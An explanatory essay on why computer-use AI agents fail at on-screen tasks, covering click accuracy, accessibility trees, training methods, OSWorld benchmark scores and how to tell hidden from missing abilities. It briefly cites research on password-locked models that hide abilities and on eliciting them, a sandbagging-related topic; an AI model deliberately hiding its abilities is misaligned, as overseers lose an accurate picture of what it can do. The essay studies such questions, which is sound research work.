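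The miss led to a second error. The screenshot agent's history recorded that it had clicked, so the agent concluded that "Case" was now in the list and moved on to the next part of the form. Another agent, Agent-S2.5, also missed the button at first, but it checked the list, saw that it still read "-None-", and eventually succeeded.

Numbering can also fail, as it did with the same button. Browser Use, the open-source software that Dai and colleagues used to number the elements, originally didn't detect the Add button, so the button had no number and an agent that could act only on numbered elements couldn't finish the task. An agent that works from screenshots can at least try again after a misclick. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 clicked the wrong place for an "Edit" button at step 27 and hit it at step 34.

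Dai and colleagues rewrote much of the element detection for Salesforce, and report that the agents would have done significantly worse without this work. With the improved detection, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 34.7% of the 300 tasks, compared with 27.0% from screenshots. Easier pointing may not account for all of this 23-task difference, because the agent using numbered elements could also choose drop-down options by their text and was instructed to check whether the previous step had worked. It still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks, so most of its failures must have had a cause that numbering doesn't remove.

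The results are mixed for newer models. *ProjGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for safety, includes a small comparison of the inputs.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Screenshot with numbered labels | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The accessibility tree helped Claude Opus 4.5 but made no difference to GPT-5.2. Both models did worst with numbered labels, although the gap for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be due to chance. If coordinates had been the main obstacle for these models, replacing them with numbered labels should have helped.

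The usefulness of an accessibility tree also depends on the descriptions that developers put into it. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of screens and recorded tasks used to train and test phone agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%. An agent can still get an undescribed button's exact position from the tree, but it may have to guess what the button does. These percentages are upper limits, because the tree doesn't distinguish meaningful pictures from decorative ones, which need no description.

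Tests built from recordings like these may make accessibility trees look more useful than they are. Among tappable graphics without text, about 70% of those tapped by the people recording the tasks had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. An agent tested on the recorded taps would therefore face fewer icons without descriptions than one tested on the whole screen.

Abhyankar and colleagues found that trees also slow an agent down, most of all in LibreOffice, whose programs have many elements. Agents using trees usually needed fewer steps, but more in Chrome and Visual Studio Code. Numbered labels added very little time. A harness can shorten the tree by leaving out elements that seem irrelevant, but if it removes one the model needs, the model can no longer choose it. The harness in *Tactile* gives the model a short list and keeps the full one in a log, so when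 an agent fails, a developer can check whether the target was missing from the full list, was filtered out, or was available but not chosen.

Screenshots and trees tend to fail on different controls, so using both is a sensible default. A screenshot may show the purpose of an icon that has no description, and a tree may give the exact position of a button that the model can see but can't hit.

### People manage with the same screens

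People successfully use the same interfaces as agents, which is an obvious objection to blaming the design. They work with the same small icons, pop-ups and menus, without a numbered list of buttons. If a person can do the task from the screen, the screen must contain enough information to do it.

Liu and colleagues reply that people watch the screen continuously, while agents get separate screenshots. A label that appears only while the mouse hovers over an icon may not be in any screenshot. A design can therefore be clear to people and still hide information from an agent.

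The design of the interface explains some failures, but probably not most of them. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the Add button in Salesforce even though the button didn't move or fade. In Li and Shi's experiment, extra frames alone barely helped, which also suggests that seeing more isn't enough.

Practice may be the more important difference. Dai and colleagues write that people who find Salesforce easy have usually had formal training, and that finding the right page can be very hard for an everyday computer user. One of their tasks takes a person 31 steps across eight pages. It may be fairer to compare an agent that has never used Salesforce with a new employee who hasn't been trained yet.

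An experiment with other ways of operating a computer also suggests that practice matters. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and Kim, 2026) recorded sighted people and blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks. The sighted participants relied mainly on the mouse and the others mainly on the keyboard. An agent given the same tasks completed 78.3% of them in its normal setup, but only 41.7% when it had to use the keyboard alone and 28.3% when it had to use a screen magnifier.

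Success fell by almost half when the mouse was taken away. This suggests that aiming the mouse wasn't this agent's main difficulty. The keyboard may have required more steps, which gives an agent more chances to fail. The agent also didn't use the keyboard and magnifier as experienced users do, which suggests that it lacked their skill with these tools.

If people do better than agents because they have had more practice, the interface is less to blame. But good design can reduce the practice an agent needs, as the labelled buttons in UI-Verse did. A company with one important application may find it cheaper to redesign a few confusing screens than to give an agent more practice. Someone building an agent for every application can't wait for every developer to redesign theirs.

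### Websites designed for agents

*Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for developers by Kulikowski and More on Google's web.dev site, describes complex hover effects, shifting layouts and fluid motion as "functionally broken for agents". They recommend keeping a button such as "Add to cart" in the same place on every page and avoiding transparent layers over controls. They also recommend using standard HTML buttons and linking each label to its field, which makes the page's accessibility tree more informative.

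Their minimum size for a control is "8 square pixels". Taken literally, that is smaller than a square three pixels wide, so they may mean eight pixels on each side. Either would be a very low minimum, since a small error is enough to miss a control of that size.

Kulikowski and More argue that all these changes also make websites better for people. That is plausible for stable layouts and properly labelled fields, which help people who use screen readers. But Liu and colleagues point out that people benefit from having several ways to do the same thing, while an agent may do better with one explicit route.

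Other proposals give agents their own interface. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that researchers should develop standard web interfaces specifically for agents, and *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents VOIX, a framework that lets websites declare what an agent can do on a page. The proposed standard WebMCP lets a website publish actions as tools that an agent can call. A hotel site, for instance, could offer a tool for choosing dates so that the agent doesn't have to operate the calendar. *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026) argues that this should prevent mistakes because an agent can go wrong each time it interprets a page.

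WebMCP is still experimental, and its details may change. Developers can join a public trial that started with version 149 of Google Chrome, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). An agent has to visit a website to find out whether it offers any tools, and the owners of complex sites will probably have to rewrite some of their code. On sites that don't adopt the standard, and in desktop programs, agents still have to find buttons and click them.

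## Has more training fixed the problem?

If software makers don't redesign their interfaces for agents, developers can give agents more practice with the existing ones. Language models learned to write from the huge amount of text already online, but there is no comparable record of how people use computers. Such a record would need millions of examples, each showing a screen, the action someone took and the screen that followed. According to the training hypothesis, agents misclick and overlook failed actions mainly because they have had so little practice using computers.

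### The shortage of data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this argument in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, replying to two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They had predicted that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an agent to do their taxes, and it would search email and shopping orders for receipts, chase missing invoices and file the form. Patel doubted this, partly because no large collection of computer-use recordings existed to train on. He borrowed a comparison from the company Mechanize, which had argued that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, even with enough computing power.

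Patel also pointed to slow feedback. An agent that learns a two-hour task by trial and error has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives some idea of what long attempts cost. Claude Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task, so eight attempts at one task would cost about $580, though a lab presumably pays less to run its own model.

He raised several objections to his own argument. Models may already learn a good deal about how interfaces work from text, training by trial and error may need fewer examples than he thought, and a model that codes well could build millions of practice interfaces. But he saw no public evidence that models had come to need less data, and he gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028.

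XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, agreed that data mattered when it released OSWorld-Verified, attributing the success of leading models mainly to extensive recordings of people doing tasks. In a follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel took the effort behind such recordings as a bad sign, because people learn new software with far less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more optimistic in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought models were held back more by trouble with the details of computer use than by a lack of intelligence, and that developers could quickly fix much of that trouble if they put in the work.

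The shortage doesn't affect every part of computer use equally. A program that knows where the target is can check a click immediately, but it can't check a tax return until the whole return is finished. So one would expect training to improve clicking sooner than performance on long tasks.

### Learning from labelled screenshots

The simplest way to train a grounder is to give it a screenshot and a description of a target, and train it to output the target's position. These examples are easy to produce, because a program can open a web page, take a screenshot and read each element's position from the page's code. Developers can also have a program generate the interface, as Xie, Deng and colleagues did for some of Jedi's training data.

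Automatic labels contain mistakes. If a menu is still sliding open when the program takes its screenshot, the recorded box may be in the wrong place, and the model learns to click beside the menu. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) filtered out such examples with a second program that detects elements from the screenshot alone. It scored the recorded box against each detected box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, and dropped the example if no score reached 0.3. A recorded box that sits 24 pixels to one side of a 40-pixel square button scores 0.25, so the example would be dropped unless the box matched another detected element.

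This kind of training usually treats only the centre of the target as correct. GUI-Actor avoids this weakness by using a heat map. Savarese and colleagues instead kept ordinary coordinates and changed what the training rewards.

### Rewarding a click inside the box

GTA1 is a set of grounding models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model looks at a screenshot and a description, and proposes several points. A point (x, y) earns the reward

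r = 1 if x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max, and r = 0 otherwise,

where the four limits are the edges of the target's box. This is the same all-or-nothing rule that ScreenSpot-Pro uses to score answers, so the model practises exactly what the test measures.

The training then compares each point with the others proposed for the same target:

Aₙ = (rₙ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model proposes eight points and two land in the box. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each hit gets A = 1.73 and each miss gets A = −0.58. The training makes points with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

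If all eight points miss or all eight hit, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that target. The method therefore works best on targets the model already hits some of the time. If the model never hits a target, it can improve there only by training on other targets.

Savarese and colleagues also tried adding two further rewards, one for writing out some reasoning before the answer and one for drawing an accurate box around the target. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. (ScreenSpot-V2 is an easier test that uses ordinary phone, desktop and web screens.)

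| What the training rewarded | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click in the box | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| A click and reasoning | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| A click and an accurate box | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| All three | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

Drawing the box lowered scores by about 8 points on the two harder tests, even though it forces the model to work out where the target ends. Reasoning made little difference except on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it lowered the score. In a separate experiment in a live Android phone environment, reasoning raised the share of tasks completed from 39% to 44%, although the model was about equally good at locating targets in still screenshots with or without it. The researchers attribute the gain to the extra information the model had to take into account in the live environment, including the user's goal and the steps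 so far.

GTA1 builds on two existing families of open models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA. Its larger version has 32 billion parameters, the same as OpenCUA-32B, so comparing the two roughly shows what the extra training added. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 63.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only from 70.2% to 72.2% on OSWorld-G. Within OSWorld-G, the score for fine-grained actions, such as placing a cursor between two characters, rose from 62.1% to 70.5%, while scores for matching text and understanding layouts barely changed. At this size, the training seems to have improved how precisely the model clicks more than how well it understands the screen.

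One score got worse, the one for refusing to click when the target isn't on the screen. OpenCUA-32B correctly refused on four of the 54 such items in OSWorld-G (7.4%), and GTA1-32B never refused. Four items are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because this reward gives a model no credit for declining to click.

A more accurate grounder also improved task completion less than a better planner did. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the agent completed 53.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks using the 7-billion-parameter grounder and 55.4% using the 32-billion-parameter one. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 while keeping the smaller grounder raised the score to 61.0%. On a similar benchmark for Windows, neither change had much effect, and all four combinations scored between 48% and 51%.

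### Learning from recordings of whole tasks

A labelled screenshot shows where a button is but not when to press it. OpenCUA's developers trained it on recordings of people carrying out tasks, which supply the sequence of screens and actions that Patel found missing. The recordings can also show people waiting for a page to load or undoing a mistake, but only if the developers leave those moments in.

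Recordings take human time to make, and someone usually has to describe what the person was trying to do. GUI-Shift doesn't need those descriptions. It trains the model to identify an action from screenshots taken before and after it, and the recording already contains the answer. This looks like good practice for verification, because an agent that checks whether its click worked has to make much the same comparison. Desktop-Delta Bench tests a similar skill, and the best models still got most keyboard shortcuts wrong on it.

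### From 12% to 90% in two years

In 2024, the best agent completed 12.2% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed 72.4%. The table shows the scores since then. The 2025 results come mostly from Savarese and colleagues, and the GPT-5.4 figure comes from heise online's *GPT-5.4*. The two most recent scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results.

| System | Date | Tasks completed |
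|---|---|---|
| Best agent in the original paper | 2024 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 28.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent with o3 | 2025 | 42.9% |
| GTA1-32B with GPT-5 | 2025 | 63.4% |
| Simular's Agent S | December 2025 | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Intelligence Indeed's agent | August 2026 | 90.2% |

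The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is probably the best evidence here for the training hypothesis. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%, and GPT-5.4, the first of OpenAI's general models with computer use built in, scored almost 28 points higher. Such a gain between two closely related models suggests that practice with computers made a large difference, although other things about the model will have changed too.

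The benchmark also changed. The first three scores are for the original version, and most of the others are for OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab made this revision by fixing more than 300 problems, such as ambiguous instructions and outdated web pages. The small GTA1 model with o3 scored 45.2% on the original and 53.1% on the revision, so a few points of the overall rise may come from a fairer test. Agents also get more steps. The original experiments allowed 15, and the current leaderboard lists 100 for the leading Claude models.

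OSWorld-Verified now has little room left to show progress. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on it, no better than Opus 4.8, even though it does considerably better than Opus 4.8 on longer tasks.

### What do the OSWorld 2.0 scores count?

When *OSWORLD 2.0* appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of its tasks. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August Simular announced a "success rate" of 73% for its agent Sai. These figures do not by themselves show that agents could finish more than three times as many long tasks.

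Both figures are partial scores, which include credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI's launch page doesn't label its number, but the same row lists Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, which is that model's partial score. OpenAI's later page for GPT-6 Astra uses the label "partial score". Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives both partial scores and full completion rates. Sai completed 28.25% of tasks in full, compared with 23.14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase in finished tasks since June was therefore fairly modest.

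Other results come from a leaderboard kept by the company Steel and from Snorkel AI's page for *OSWORLD 2.0*. Snorkel and Simular helped create the benchmark.

| System | Partial score | Completed in full | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
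| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Google, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
| Sai, later run | 77.3% | 41.7% | Simular, on the newer release OSWorld 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, later run | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel's leaderboard |

Small differences in this table mean little, because with 108 tasks and a score near 30%, the usual margin of error is about 9 points either way. In Snorkel's run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost as many tasks as Sai, but in Simular's comparison it was 5 points behind. Steel warns that the two releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, so better agents may not account for all of the rise from about 30% to above 40%. Epoch AI charts only full completion, which is the better guide for someone who needs a finished expense claim.

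OpenAI and Anthropic have each released newer models. OpenAI advertises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision.

These tasks are a reasonable stand-in for the tax return that Douglas and Bricken had in mind, since many involve gathering records from several places and submitting a form. An agent that finishes 44% of them isn't reliable enough to file someone's taxes unsupervised. But the best score was about 20% in June, and Patel gave even odds for 2028.

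### Everything improved at once

Rising scores can't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate clicking, because developers changed many other things at the same time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23.1% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets and GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3%, while the partial score on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. But OpenAI credits Astra's overall progress to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it also trained the model specifically for professional tasks.

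The comparison suggests a rough upper limit on the gain from better clicking. Misses on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two-thirds, while the credit the model failed to earn on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. If the other changes also helped, better clicking produced less than that fifth. Its contribution could be well below that, because few controls in ordinary office work are as small as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and Sol may already have been hitting most of the office controls.

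Scores can rise substantially without more training. On Snorkel's leaderboard, Opus 5 completes 33.0% of the tasks at medium reasoning effort and 44.3% at maximum. Letting a model send several actions at once raised Opus 4.7's score from 13.9% to 18.2%, though its partial score stayed at about 49%. Savarese and colleagues had the planner propose eight actions at each step and a judge model choose among them, which added about 2 points on OSWorld.

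Some developers give the harness most of the credit. 赵 (2026) reports in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, an article on a Hangzhou news site, that Intelligence Indeed's founder attributes its record of 90.2% to the system that divides up tasks, chooses tools and recovers from errors, not to the underlying model. The company refined that system over seven years of work with business customers. It also sells the system, so he has a reason to emphasise it.

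Sai also combines several changes, using one model to plan, specialist models to locate targets and check results, and code for many of the steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes another agent that adds shell commands to mouse and keyboard actions on OSWorld 2.0. In those runs, the same Qwen model operated the computer, played the simulated user and judged the parts that a script couldn't. Those judgments make up about 12% of the benchmark's total score, so the choice of judge can also slightly affect results.

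One of Simular's examples shows how an agent can lose credit without misclicking. The task was to book the vaccinations a patient still needed. GPT-5.6 Sol read the patient's name, "Jeniffer", from a document and typed the usual spelling, "Jennifer", four times. The website accepted it, and Sol scored zero. Opus 4.7 saw three hepatitis B doses on the record and marked the course complete, but the doses were too close together and the patient needed another. It scored 0.4. Sai copied the name directly from the file, calculated the intervals and got full marks. Simular chose the example to advertise its product, but training an agent to click more accurately would not fix either kind of mistake.

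### Does practice carry over to unfamiliar software?

No developer can train an agent on every program, so the value of training depends on how well it carries over to new ones. When Anthropic introduced computer use in 2024, it reported that it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs and that the skill carried over to others. This suggests that Claude already knew a good deal about menus, dialogs and forms, and mainly had to learn to turn that knowledge into mouse and keyboard actions. It also supports Patel's first objection to his own argument, that text may teach a model how interfaces work.

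The skill that carried over was still limited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following year, completed only 28.0% of OSWorld tasks. Anthropic's account doesn't compare Claude with a version trained on many programs, so it can't show how much the narrow training limited the model.

GTA1's results vary by type of software, and a shortage of practice could explain the pattern. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the larger model found 83.5% of the targets in office programs and 52.8% of those in creative ones. For icons alone, the figures were 64.2% and 25.9%. Office icons such as "bold" and "save" appear in many programs, while a video editor's icons may appear in only a few. But creative programs may also have smaller, more crowded controls, so practice isn't the only possible explanation. The researchers mention that GTA1 had trouble selecting custom foreground and background colours in GIMP, an image editor.

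The drop in scores from OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0 is weaker evidence. The new benchmark adds unfamiliar software, including a music notation program and an audio editor, but its tasks also take about 48 times as long. An agent that can use the software may therefore still fail because it loses track of the task.

OS-Omni gives a clearer comparison because people do about equally well on all its platforms. Gemini 4 Argon completed nearly all the Linux tasks but fewer than a fifth of the iOS ones. OSWorld runs on Linux, so developers have had good reason to train for it. Part of the gap may come from the phone's gestures and picker wheels, but a person who learns these in one app can use them in the next.

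GPT-6 Astra also did much worse on iOS than on Linux, yet it seems very good at learning unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A model that can work out the rules of a new game should be able to work out a picker wheel. Either the model has trouble seeing and controlling the wheel on the phone, or it can learn how the wheel works but doesn't stop to do so during a task.

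## How can one tell a hidden ability from a missing one?

GPT-6 Astra's low score on iOS could reflect a hidden ability or a missing one. People suspect a hidden ability mainly because models complete much longer tasks in code than on screens.

### Hours in code, minutes on screens

METR, a research group, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine benchmarks, mostly from published scores. For software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, but were growing about as fast as in the other domains, which put computer use roughly two years behind.

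METR suggested poor tooling as one possible cause. It cited the original OSWorld paper's figure of 75% for inaccurate clicks, but misread this as the share of failures that those clicks caused. METR also noted that agents on WebArena had about as short a horizon even though they can read a page's structure as text, which counts against this explanation.

The estimate for OSWorld is very uncertain, because METR had only overall scores to work with. Its method assumes that the chance of completing a task depends on the task's length t and the model's horizon h:

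p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h/t))),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR borrowed a β of about 0.6 from its software tasks. With that value, a model with a 10-minute horizon completes 50% of 10-minute tasks and about 35% of 20-minute tasks.

The same formula gives a rough update for Claude Opus 4.8. The model completes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, which implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. Its 20.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median is 1.6 hours, implies about 20 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours on software tasks for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). That is 35 to 55 times the computer-use horizons, so the gap seems about as wide as it was in 2025.

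These figures are approximate. The calculation treats every task as if it had the median length, and the agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* could do part of their work in code. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

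Even a large gap doesn't prove that the ability is hidden. A model that can keep track of a long programming job might still lose track of a long expense claim, even if it could operate the website, because the two kinds of work differ in other ways. A faulty program usually produces an error message, and models have had far more code to learn from than recordings of office work. METR also describes its software tasks as self-contained and well specified, while an expense claim may depend on an employee number in an old report.

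### The "unhobbling" argument

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made an influential early case for hidden ability. He argued that models learn a great deal in training but are "hobbled" in ways that stop them from using it, and he called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". For example, early models had to answer hard maths problems immediately, but they did much better when prompted to write out their working.

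Aschenbrenner listed the inability to use a computer among the remaining hobbles. He thought models would soon be able to join video calls, send messages and use ordinary applications. He considered this the most straightforward of three steps towards an AI coworker. The other two were giving models the background knowledge a new employee picks up and letting them work on a problem for much longer.

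Some of his best evidence came from METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and a later version with better tools and harness completed nearly 40%. All three used the same base model, but the later versions had more training, so they may have learned some new abilities as well as showing old ones.

The idea of unhobbling has the same ambiguity. Aschenbrenner uses the term for longer inputs, calculators, and harnesses in which several models criticise each other's work. He also writes that models may need a new kind of training to learn the skills for long projects, and that a useful AI coworker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. Whether a gain comes from uncovering an ability or adding one may not matter for predicting when agents will be useful, but it matters a great deal for judging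 what an existing model could do with a better way to click.

### What counts as hidden

A model has a hidden ability if it fails a task but would succeed if someone removed a stated obstacle without adding anything that solves the task.

A claim that an agent has a hidden ability can be tested if it names the obstacle. For example, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5's score stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so the step limit was hiding very little ability. Some other obstacle may still be hiding more.

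The condition that the fix adds no ability of its own is harder to apply. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, it is reasonable to ask it to act as a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. For a computer-use agent, a harness that clicks whichever button the model names would pass this test, while one that suggests which button to press next would not.

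Researchers disagree about whether training can count as removing an obstacle. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. That standard seems too strict for clicking. If a model gives its coordinates on the wrong scale, a few training examples might correct the scale without teaching it anything about the task itself, such as how to file an expense claim. But the more examples the training uses, and the more they resemble the test, the less the result shows about what the model could do before training.

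Suppose an agent fails to file an expense claim, then succeeds after its developers train it on 10,000 recordings of people filing claims. The training most likely taught it the ability. Now suppose the developers instead leave the planner unchanged and attach a new grounder. The planner outputs "the button that attaches a receipt", and the grounder picks a paper-clip icon that the planner wouldn't have identified. The pair can now file the claim, but part of the ability comes from the grounder.

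An agent might also succeed on its third attempt with nothing changed. In that case the ability was unreliable, and the first two failures wrongly suggested it was missing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the chance of success. A task is practically impossible for the model below the first, which is tiny, and reliably achievable above the second, which is much higher. Between the two, the model succeeds occasionally, and one success may be a lucky guess.

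Many tasks fall into this middle range. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 may also have been able to do some of the tasks it always failed. METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a 20% chance of success would fail all six runs about 26% of the time.

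### Five tests and how they mislead

Before looking for a hidden ability, researchers should check that the agent really failed. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the scoring programs rejected acceptable work in five of the 23 failed runs from WebArena, but in none of the 24 from WorkArena. In one of the WebArena runs, the agent correctly listed the five books the task asked for but scored zero.

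If the failure is real, at least five tests can help to explain it.

| Test | Result that suggests a hidden ability | Result that suggests a missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the planner and change the grounder | Success rises as the grounder gets more accurate | Success barely changes, even with a very accurate grounder |
| Give the model the same task in text | It completes the task | It makes the same mistakes |
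| Supply perfect clicks | Its plan works | Its plan fails although every click lands |
| Repeat the attempt | It sometimes succeeds, by a sensible route | Every attempt fails in much the same way |
| Train it on a few examples | It improves quickly, including on other software | It improves slowly, and only on the software in the examples |

**Changing the grounder.** A new grounder may add knowledge as well as accuracy, as Jedi may have done for GPT-4o. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the planner describe each target by its appearance and position, so the grounder doesn't need to know what the control does. The test can also miss a hidden ability if the planner's descriptions are vague.

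A text version of a task removes the clicking, but it may also be easier. Renaming 200 files takes one command in a terminal but hundreds of actions with a mouse, so success in the terminal doesn't show that the model could keep going on the screen. Text also makes mistakes easier to notice, so a success shows that the model understood the job, but not whether clicking or checking its work was the obstacle on the screen. A failure is ambiguous too, because the model may know where a setting is in a menu but not the command that changes it.

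One way to test this is to have a person or a program accurately carry out every click the model asks for. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did something similar with questions about images and video. They split ten tasks into 46 steps and gave 12 models the correct answers to the earlier steps. If a model still failed, the difficulty was probably in the final step.

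On tasks that mainly required reasoning, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72%, so just over half the errors came from the earlier steps. On tasks about space and time, 72% to 75% of the errors remained, which suggests that the models had more trouble with those abilities themselves. The step a model did worst on was rarely the most important one to fix. In one task, giving the model the correct answer to a single step raised accuracy from 27% to 65%, even though it did worse on another step when tested on that step separately. By analogy, even if an agent scores lowest on clicking small icons, fixing that might not help it most.

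Hu and colleagues also gave the models wrong answers to the earlier steps, which improved accuracy on the reasoning tasks for ten of the 12 models. A wrong answer can apparently still help by showing how to approach the problem. So if a box around the Save button helps an agent, it may be because the box shows that the next step is to save, as well as where to click. Researchers could check this by sometimes drawing the box around the wrong button. A human helper may also add knowledge unintentionally, for example by choosing the right one of two Save icons.

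An agent that repeats a task may eventually succeed by chance. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On a question with four possible answers, random guessing has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. An agent is much less likely to produce a correct spreadsheet by chance, but it could still guess a yes-or-no setting correctly. Reading how it reached the result can help distinguish ability from luck. Repeated attempts also make an agent look more useful than it is if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, or if the agent did something irreversible during a failed attempt, such as sending an email.

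One test is to train the model on a few examples. A model that already has the ability should need little training to show it, and much less than a model that lacks it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this difference. They note that an ordinary score may not reveal it, because models with and without the ability can score the same before training, and both can improve with more data.

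Their measure adds up how much a model still has to learn at each training example:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the fully trained model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits, and a lower number means the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer.

Suppose two models start with an error of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first model's error falls steadily to 0.5 bits within 10 examples and stays there, its error above that final level adds up to about 7.5 bits. If the second model's error falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the total is about 750 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first seems to have already had the ability, while the second seems to have learned it during training.

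A quick gain from a few training examples doesn't prove that the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so a model can learn something new very quickly. They also show that learning the expected format causes an early improvement that has little to do with the ability itself. For instance, a model that answers four-option multiple-choice questions in full sentences might score zero because the scoring program accepts only a letter. After a few examples it answers with letters and scores 25%, even if it is guessing. An agent that learns to write its clicks in the right format could show a similar jump without getting any better at its tasks.

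### The order of repairs changes the result

All of these tests can fail to find a hidden ability if a second obstacle is in the way. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 40. The table divides up the other 60. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What would have saved the task | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only better clicking | 5 | The agent keeps missing the same tiny icon, however often it tries |
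| Only better verification | 10 | It closes a program that is still saving |
| Either one | 30 | It misses a button once, and a second try would have worked |
| Both together | 5 | It keeps missing a tiny icon, and later closes the program too early |
| Neither | 10 | It misunderstands the instructions |

With better clicking alone, the agent completes the original 40 tasks plus 5 and 30 more. The other combinations work the same way.

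| | Verification not fixed | Verification fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking not fixed | 40 | 80 |
| Clicking fixed | 75 | 90 |

Fixing clicking lets the agent complete 35 more tasks if the developers do it first, but only 10 more if they fix verification first, because the agent then already notices most of its misses and tries again. Two research teams could therefore correctly report gains of 35 and 10 points from the same improvement in clicking.

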